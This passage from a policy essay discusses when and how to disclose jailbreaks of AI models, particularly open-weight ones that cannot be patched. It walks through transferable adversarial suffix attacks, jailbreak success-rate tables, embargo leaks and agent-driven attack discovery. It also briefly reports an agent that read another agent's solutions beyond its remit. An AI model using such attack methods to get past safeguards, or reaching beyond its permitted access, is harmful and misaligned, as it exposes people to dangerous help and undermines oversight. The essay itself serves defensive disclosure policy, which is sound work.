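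The defences that work best on closed models don't come with the weights either. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the safety classifier. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, equipped its GLM-5.3 model with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, critics object that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

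Refusal training is the only safeguard stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Developers add refusal behavior late in training, and more training can weaken or remove it while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists removable guardrails as the main drawback of open models.

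Keeping a jailbreak secret still protects people, even though a capable attacker could retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Retraining a large model takes skill and expensive hardware that using a jailbreak doesn't require. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such a group is much more likely to paste in a prompt than to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

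### The 2023 attack that spread from open models to closed ones

Open models can also help people attack closed ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searched for strings of text to add to a harmful request so that a model would comply. The search relied on the model's internal calculations, which only someone with the weights can see. The team therefore ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, small open models built on Meta's LLaMA, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights it didn't have.

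The attack success rates below cover 388 harmful requests that the team had not used in the search.

| Model | Developer | Request alone | With one string | With any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | Google | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

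These rates are out of date, and they weren't fully comparable even in 2023. For PaLM-2, the team sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Claude 2's low rate may be partly due to a filter that seemed to check prompts in Anthropic's chat product but not in its API.

Zou and colleagues thought the rate on GPT-3.5 was high probably because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. That made Vicuna in some sense a distilled copy, and in image recognition, attacks were already known to carry over well between distilled models. They didn't test this explanation by making similar copies of each commercial model. They did find that strings computed on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers carried over best on average, but that average covered several closed models, so it doesn't show that a copy of Claude is the best tool for attacking Claude.

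Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but don't say how long before. They expected the published examples to stop working on the closed models, but didn't know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. Meta's Llama 2 was open-weight, so the warning could help Meta only with later models and any copies it ran itself. Zou and colleagues don't mention telling the makers of the other open models they attacked, such as Falcon and Pythia.

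### Why open weights matter to closed developers

Zou and colleagues doubted that filters would stop attacks like theirs, because researchers had broken every comparable detector for image models. So far this looks too pessimistic for the best-protected closed models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Willison wondered in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and thought its Constitutional Classifiers were relevant. Anthropic trains these classifiers from written rules about what the model may discuss. One of them checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

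Attackers can still practise on the open models, however. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now runs the testing company Gray Swan. In September 2026, he discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The developer of a closed model can notice and ban an account that sends thousands of failed attacks, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded model. An attacker can therefore refine a prompt in private and send the closed model only the finished version.

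Distillation may make it easier to transfer attacks from open models to closed ones. If a laboratory has trained an open model on Claude's answers, attackers may have a much better stand-in for Claude than they had in 2023. This is an inference, but it fits the finding by Angell and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent text similarly. A researcher who breaks an open model should therefore test the attack on closed models too and warn their developers, who can still patch them.

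### What "the next release is the patch" can mean

Because nobody can recall a released model, the closest thing to a patch is a better successor. Barton-Cooper's test on 23 models included seven with open weights:

| Model | Maker | Lowest reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Not tested | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 99.4% | 97.2% |
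| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 99.4% | No such mode |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 20.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13.4% | 0% |

Without reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 99% on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 20% on the newer Kimi K3. With reasoning set high, Kimi K3 refused every time and labeled the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records. Users who switch to Kimi K3 get this protection without adding a classifier.

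DeepSeek's three models are about equally vulnerable to the jailbreak, so a new release fixes a jailbreak only if the developer works on the problem. Even after a newer release, anyone who keeps Kimi K2.5 has a model as vulnerable as before. The person running Kimi K3 decides whether it reasons before answering, so an attacker can choose the more vulnerable setting.

Resistance to one jailbreak is also weak evidence of resistance to others. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of the seven without reasoning, yet it refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

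GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was also easy to attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer. They used different attacks from Barton-Cooper's, so their figures don't show that GLM-5.3 is weaker than GLM-5.2. Still, an attacker who upgraded would have had little trouble getting past the safeguards and would have gained a more capable model. A strong model that can be attacked successfully 20% of the time can be more dangerous than a weak one at 99%.

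### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2023, Vicuna was useful mainly for practice because it couldn't help much with anything dangerous. The best open models of 2026 are dangerous themselves. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic had announced that ability in Claude Mythos Preview only five months earlier and had kept it from the general public.

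The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which gave a similar estimate, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

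The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

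These estimates matter for embargoes because 93 days is about as long as the standard 90-day fix window. Suppose a researcher reports an attack on a leading closed model in January and the developer blocks it by April. By then, an open model about as capable as the closed one was in January may be available. If the attack also works on the open model, an attacker can get the same help from a copy that nobody can patch.

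### Telling the maker

The best time to tell the maker of an open model about an attack is before it releases the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, and Z.ai could still have improved every copy that the public would later download. Anthropic's results suggest that Z.ai needed longer or didn't use the time well.

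Outsiders usually find an attack after an open-weight model is released, when a warning can help the maker protect only its own service and its next model. They should still send the warning promptly, since the maker may already be training that next model. The objection is that the maker receives a working attack, which may also work on its competitors' closed models, and can't patch the copies already in use. The warning may also be hard to deliver, since the leading Chinese laboratories are outside the Frontier Model Forum's channel.

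### Telling the companies that host the model

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models, so many use them through hosting companies or intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used there in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). A host runs the model on its own servers, so it can add a safety classifier even if the maker didn't supply one. Microsoft protected users of Meta's Llama 3 this way after Skeleton Key.

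A host could also require the model to reason before answering. Barton-Cooper suggests switching reasoning on automatically when a request looks suspicious, which would limit the extra cost and delay. In the test, reasoning stopped the jailbreak on Kimi K3 but made almost no difference on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

However, there are many hosts, and if each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the attack, telling 20 of them would carry a 33% chance of at least one leak. A host may also lose customers if it blocks more requests than its competitors, and the model's maker can't force hosts to use a filter. Attackers with enough money can avoid hosts' filters by renting computers and running the model themselves.

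Even so, briefing a few of the largest hosts is probably the most useful step after a release. The Forum's cloud companies could protect many users of Chinese models without anyone sending an attack to a Chinese laboratory.

### Publishing the finding but not the attack

A finding might be that one technique defeats five named models, along with the success rate for each. A working attack is the prompt itself, or a program that produces such prompts. A researcher can reasonably publish both for a closed model once its developer has blocked the attack. The developer of an open model can't block it, so the researcher can publish the finding but should keep the working attack private indefinitely.

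Zou and colleagues avoided quoting their full attack strings but released the program that generated them. This was arguably worse, because the program can keep producing new strings after a developer blocks the known ones. They argued that the method was simple, that others had published similar ones, and that any dedicated team would eventually find it. They also thought their attack added little harm "for the time being", because people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. Models were doing so by 2026, and the case for releasing such a program is now much weaker.

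Barton-Cooper, by contrast, published the results without the prompt. The objection is that outsiders can't check the results or build defences against the attack, while a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct it from the published techniques. The private report for AI safety institutes and affected developers partly addresses this. It would make sense to offer the report to large hosts as well, because they may be the only ones who can stop the attack on an open model.

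Published success rates can help attackers choose a target. This risk is serious when a closed model has a weakness nobody suspected. It matters less for open models, whose safeguards are already known to be easy to bypass, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out. Honest companies can also use the rates to see which models need an extra filter before customers use them.

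### Publishing defences

Someone disclosing an attack could instead publish a filter, a set of training examples or advice on settings, so that every host and business using the model could protect itself without joining an embargo. Small hosts that no one would think to brief would benefit most.

A defence can reveal the attack it is meant to stop, as the Linux patches did with Meltdown. AI has made it cheap to work out an attack from its fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. Training examples for a jailbreak filter would reveal even more than a software fix, because they are examples of the attack. A downloadable filter would also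 let attackers test new prompts against it in private until one got through.

General advice to hosts, such as checking a model's answers as well as the prompts or keeping reasoning switched on, carries much less risk because it doesn't reveal how any particular jailbreak works. The discloser can give the examples privately to hosts that have shown they will use them.

### Waiting until few people use the model

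The last option is to say nothing until most users have moved to a newer model. They replace open models quickly when a better one arrives every few months, so a late disclosure would affect fewer businesses.

But nobody can count private copies, and OpenRouter's rankings show only what its own customers choose. Waiting also leaves companies that still use the model unaware of the problem, and the maker of the next model may repeat it. Gemini's history in Barton-Cooper's test shows that one attack can work on several generations of a model.

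A model stays just as capable when few people use it. Its help with hacking may become less valuable as software owners fix the flaws it can find, but help with a chemical weapon doesn't go out of date in the same way, so a dangerous open model could remain dangerous long after its ordinary users have left.

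## Leaks, rediscovery and the length of the fix window

Anyone who holds back an attack relies on it staying secret. That becomes less likely every day, because someone may leak the attack or find it independently. But publishing early gives everyone the attack while some developers are still working on a fix.

### How a jailbreak gets out

One careless message can give away a jailbreak, because it may fit in a sentence, while a software flaw usually takes longer to explain. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* (2026) describes a jailbreak that affected 12 models from six companies. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward researchers who find flaws in AI models, keeps the full prompts for paying customers. But its public summary gives the main idea in one sentence, and a skilled reader might not need much more.

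0DIN's customers are also a risk. 0DIN advertises early access to jailbreaks, so companies that have no model to fix may learn of one while developers are still fixing their models.

Security companies often get early notice of software flaws so that they can protect their customers, but some want to be first to write about them. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case from that November. Semgrep, the security company where Space Rogue works, had notice of a serious flaw due to become public within a day. Somebody else blogged about it some six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Companies that sell jailbreak filters would also be tempted to publish first.

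A new filter can give away an attack even if its developer publishes nothing. An attacker who finds that Claude has begun to refuse a certain kind of prompt can guess that such prompts used to work, then try them on Gemini. Claude Fable 5's users see a notice when its classifier blocks a request, which helps honest programmers but also helps anyone trying to work out what the classifier recognises. Developers could make a new filter less conspicuous by releasing it with other updates, or by all switching theirs on the same day.

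Someone could also steal the report. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. The next month, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by the startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but thought Cathedral had overstated the risk. Both groups were researchers, but a criminal with similar access could read a briefing in someone's inbox, and would need to break into only one of the companies that received it.

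Reports also spread once people start arguing about them. By 16 June 2026, four days after the government's order, Anthropic had shared the White House's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak with Katie Moussouris, who was discussing it with a journalist whom Willison quoted. Nobody is known to have broken a promise, but the government and the companies had not agreed on a rule for who could see the report.

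The person who found the flaw may lose patience too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public. They see the case as a warning of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or go back on commitments.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

An embargo on disclosing flaws in PHP broke in October 2026, and the case shows several of these risks at once. PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026).

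OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Calif found the flaw in August, and PHP's maintainers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October.

On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News wrote that two serious PHP flaws would soon be announced, citing a "reliable source" and giving the planned time. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) reports that screenshots spread quickly, another user added which versions were affected, and the security company watchTowr then confirmed the flaws. The forum user hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP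 news embargo comes clean*. Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation separately accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

The maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October. Many sites went offline as a precaution while they waited. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm it had installed.

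Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws about three days before the forum post and four days before the patches came out. Whoever made the attempt may have heard about the flaws from someone on the list or found them independently. Either way, an attacker knew about the flaws while the embargo still seemed to be holding, so the lack of a visible leak is poor evidence that attackers don't have a flaw.

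The PHP maintainers at least had a patch almost ready. If a jailbreak leaked two days early, one company might have its filter running while another had barely started. The leak would probably also be more useful to attackers, because "two serious flaws in PHP" leaves them a lot of code to search, while a similar hint about a jailbreak could contain the whole idea.

Moussouris compared the case to a 2008 flaw in the internet's address system, which many vendors also had to fix together. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) predicts that such disclosures will become much more common as AI tools examine the same widely used code.

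### Whether a cross-developer briefing has leaked

None of the published accounts of cross-developer briefings from 2023 to 2026 describes a leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list many faults in how companies handle jailbreak reports, but leaks are not among them.

That is only mildly reassuring, because neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum has disclosed enough about its briefings for outsiders to tell whether any have leaked. A leak would also be hard to recognise. The forum post about PHP gave a date that only an insider could have supplied, but a jailbreak on social media looks much the same whether the person posting it heard about it from a briefed company or worked it out alone.

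A sender could give each recipient a slightly different version of the prompt, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its recipient. This wouldn't work if someone passed on only the idea. It might still make recipients more careful, though it could also make them feel distrusted.

### Finding the same attack twice

Two people working on the same models with the same published techniques may well find the same attack. Barton-Cooper and Pliny the Liberator developed similar jailbreaks. University researchers also found the model-stealing flaw, about two months after the original team warned OpenAI and Google. This should become more common as AI agents also look for attacks.

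*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to improve on more than 30 published methods of attack, with little human involvement. The agents tested each new method, looked at the results and tried again. They achieved the following attack success rates:

| Target | Best earlier method | Best method from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI | 48% | 80% |
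| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore malicious instructions in the text it reads | 82% | 100% |

The first test covered 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the second, the attacker only had to make the model print a harmless word, but the agents succeeded every time even though they had developed their methods on unrelated models. All the methods need access to the target's internal calculations, so they don't work directly on a closed model. They are a more immediate problem for developers that release their classifiers.

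The two best agents, one using Claude Opus 4.6 and the other Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, independently found the same idea, but two separate runs with Opus against OpenAI's classifier produced very different methods. Rediscovery therefore seems likely when many agents work on a problem, though the next agent won't necessarily find a particular attack.

Agents did far worse without the library of earlier methods. This favours secrecy, because other people's agents can't build on an attack that stays private. The researchers nevertheless released all their attacks and code, arguing that secrecy only helps attackers who would find such methods anyway. Their result suggests that those attackers might need considerably longer without the published attacks.

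The experiment also produced a small leak. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same computers, read its latest solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. A company with several teams of agents looking for jailbreaks will need to restrict what those agents can read, as it would for staff.

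An embargo protects people only if the attack is hard to replace. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, which the developer had worked hard to prevent, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Keeping a jailbreak of the second kind secret for 90 days achieves very little, because an attacker can find another just as quickly. Secrecy protects people much more when a jailbreak gets past the strongest safeguards.

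### How long the windows were

Actual fix windows varied from a few weeks to about a year. Some of the periods below are defined slightly differently because not every case had an embargo or a clear end.

| Case | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | 90 days | The researchers published on the deadline |
| Model stealing, 2023–2024 | About 90 days | OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces |
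| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Unknown | Anthropic published |
| CERT/CC's two jailbreaks, 2025 | 17 to 50 days, depending on the company | CERT/CC published |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, 2025–2026 | About a year | Barton-Cooper published the results without the prompt |
| 0DIN's jailbreak, 2025–2026 | 204 days | 0DIN published a summary |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 18 days from the order to its withdrawal | Anthropic had trained a new classifier |
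| PHP, 2026 | About two months | The maintainers published a day early after the leak |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic and OpenAI announced them but withheld the methods |

The length of each fix window depended more on whether somebody had set a date, as the model-stealing team did and Barton-Cooper did not, than on how hard the flaw was to fix. Anthropic had the most urgent deadline because it was earning nothing from Fable 5 until the government let the model return.

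0DIN disclosed its jailbreak on 18 December 2025 and published it on 10 July 2026. It tested the jailbreak on requests about nerve agents, anthrax and illegal drugs, among other things. In its entry, 0DIN rated the flaw's severity "Low" but its social impact "Significant Risk". A developer that looked only at the severity rating might have seen no reason to hurry. 0DIN didn't record in the entry whether any of the six companies fixed the flaw.

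Transluce's usual limit is 60 days, but it may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. It may also keep back some examples of an attack so that it can test the fix on inputs the developer hasn't seen. This is sensible for jailbreaks, because a developer can easily train a classifier to recognise the reported examples without stopping the underlying attack.

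Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has a record of retaliating against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers better, but it also exposes users to some risk that they can't do anything about.

Deadlines for disclosing software vulnerabilities are getting shorter. Google's Project Zero will cut its limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). AI developers who keep treating 90 days as the standard will be copying a rule that the best-known team using it will have dropped.

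A 30-day limit would be hard for organisations with few staff to meet. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists slowed PHP's work on one flaw for months. The largest AI companies don't face these constraints, but a small developer with an open-weight model might.

### OpenAI's five stages

After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

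1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
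5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

This keeps the list short during the longest part of the work and widens it near the end, when a leak would do less damage. Telling governments third also gives officials a technical assessment along with the warning, which they apparently lacked in the Fable 5 case.

OpenAI would base early access on how many people an organisation protects or what protective role it has, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. Mistral and SpaceXAI would probably qualify for a warning about a jailbreak, since both run models for the public and need time to change them. Each recipient would get only the information it needed to do its job. A developer might need the working prompt, for example, while a filter might be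 enough for a host.

The software's maintainers would make the final decision about whom to tell. No single company has that role for a cross-model attack, because Anthropic can't decide for Google when Gemini is ready. Companies that adopted these stages for jailbreaks would first have to agree on a coordinator.

OpenAI would reconsider the date if attackers began using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch exposed it, or if slow repairs increased the danger. It hasn't decided how long the window should normally last, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views. It also warned that there may be little time to fix a flaw if attackers' AI tools are only slightly behind those that found it.

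### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026

In a much larger case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

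The flaws are in the mathematics, so no vendor can patch them. Users have to move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many other organisations will presumably take longer, so a 90-day deadline for publishing the methods would make no sense.

Anthropic had been much more open that July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to base how much it publishes on who could be harmed today, which would also be a reasonable test for jailbreaks.

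Withholding details caused problems. A week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the joint statement, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The statement was meant to reassure people that there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards were safe. A developer that announces a jailbreak without publishing the prompt could also reassure people by naming the models that are no longer vulnerable.

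Two rivals working separately found weaknesses, but they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. The statement also quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing honest research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. During a jailbreak embargo, developers could similarly stop their own models from helping people rediscover the attack. This would slow some people down, but in the *Claudini* experiment an agent using Kimi K2.6 did about as well as the one using Claude.

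### When to publish: an illustration

A simple model can show how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that attackers have a constant chance of getting hold of the attack each day, whether through a leak or rediscovery. The chance that they have it by day *T* is then:

p(T) = 1 − e^(−λT)

The rate λ sets how quickly the secret gets out. The other quantities are:

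- *a*, the daily harm if attackers have the attack privately and every model is vulnerable
- *b*, the daily harm if the attack is public and every model is vulnerable
- *R(T)*, the share of all model use that belongs to briefed developers who haven't finished their fixes by day *T*
- *U*, the share that belongs to developers who haven't had a briefing

If the finder waits another day, attackers may already be using the attack on everything still vulnerable, so the expected harm is a·p·(R + U). If the finder publishes, everyone can attack the briefed developers who are still working, and the harm is b·R. The model assumes that the unbriefed developers protect their users as soon as they read about the attack. Publishing is therefore better once a·p·(R + U) is greater than b·R, which rearranges to:

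a·p·U > (b − a·p)·R

The left side is the harm that continued secrecy does to users of unbriefed developers, and the right side is the extra harm that publication would do to users of briefed developers whose fixes aren't ready.

Suppose λ = 0.01, a = 0.5 and b = 1. The attack then has a 45% chance of leaking or being rediscovered by day 60, 59% by day 90 and 87% by day 204. Of the two developers briefed, one needs 14 days to fix its model and the other needs 60. The best publication date depends on their market shares.

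| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Fast developer's share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow developer's share | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Unbriefed share, U | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| a·p·U on day 14 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| (b − a·p)·R on day 14 | 0.280 | 0.028 |
| When to publish | Day 60 | Day 14 |

In the first example, publishing on day 14 would expose the slow developer's many users to attack by anyone. The chance of a leak keeps growing, but on day 59 the left side is still 0.045 and the right side is 0.233, so the finder should wait for the fix on day 60. In the second example, the slow developer has so few users that the unbriefed developers' users matter more.

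The harm from getting the date wrong can be added up over the 46 days between the two fixes. One unit is the harm from one day when the attack is public and every model is vulnerable.

| Choice | Harm in the first example | Harm in the second example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish on day 14 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Wait until day 60 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Waiting does the same harm in both examples because half of all use is still vulnerable in each. Publishing early does about four times as much harm as waiting in the first example and less than half as much in the second.

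The second result is close, however. If λ were half as large, the right date would be day 26. A finder who had left out developers with 47% of the market would do better to brief more of them than to publish, because those developers could then work on a fix while the attack was still secret.

### Copies that nobody can patch

Downloaded copies of open-weight models change the result because their share of *R* never falls to zero, even if their developer was briefed.

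Suppose that in the first example 5% of use is on such copies and the unbriefed share is 15%. When the slow developer finishes on day 60, *R* is still 0.05. The finder now has to wait until day 70, when the secret is slightly more likely than not to be out.

If unpatchable copies make up 10% and the unbriefed share is also 10%, the finder should never publish. The chance *p* can't exceed 1, so a·p·U is at most 0.05, and the other side falls only to 0.05 when *p* reaches 1. With these values of *a* and *b*, the same is true whenever the share of unpatchable copies is at least as large as the unbriefed share.

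The model is unrealistic here because it allows only two options, publishing everything or publishing nothing. A finder can also publish the results without the prompt, as Barton-Cooper did, and let the unbriefed developers ask for the details.

### What the model leaves out

Developers who haven't been briefed can't really fix their models on the day they hear about an attack. If they need two weeks, their users face a public attack for two weeks, whether the finder publishes on day 14 or day 60. This exposure is a reason to brief developers, but it does little to justify delaying publication.

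The model also assumes that fixing half of the AI systems halves the harm, but attackers can switch to a system that is still vulnerable. That possibility would favour waiting for even the developer with a 3% share to fix its system, if that system was capable enough to be dangerous.

Treating λ as constant is also too simple. The PHP secret became public two days before the planned disclosure, while many organisations were preparing for it. A jailbreak that combines well-known techniques will be easier to rediscover than an unusual one, and agents will probably shorten the time to rediscover either kind. A reliable rate can't be estimated from the known cases of rediscovery, because people are more likely to write about an embargo when something goes wrong.

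The model's most important omission may be that deadlines put pressure on developers. It treats 60 days as the time the slow developer needs, but companies often finish when they have to. If a firm 45-day deadline in the first example made this developer finish on day 45, the harm after day 14 would fall from 3.5 to about 2.0. If the developer missed the deadline and the finder published anyway, 15 days of public attacks on 30% of all use would raise that harm to about 6.5. By these numbers, the shorter deadline is worth setting only if the developer has at least a two-in-three chance of meeting it.
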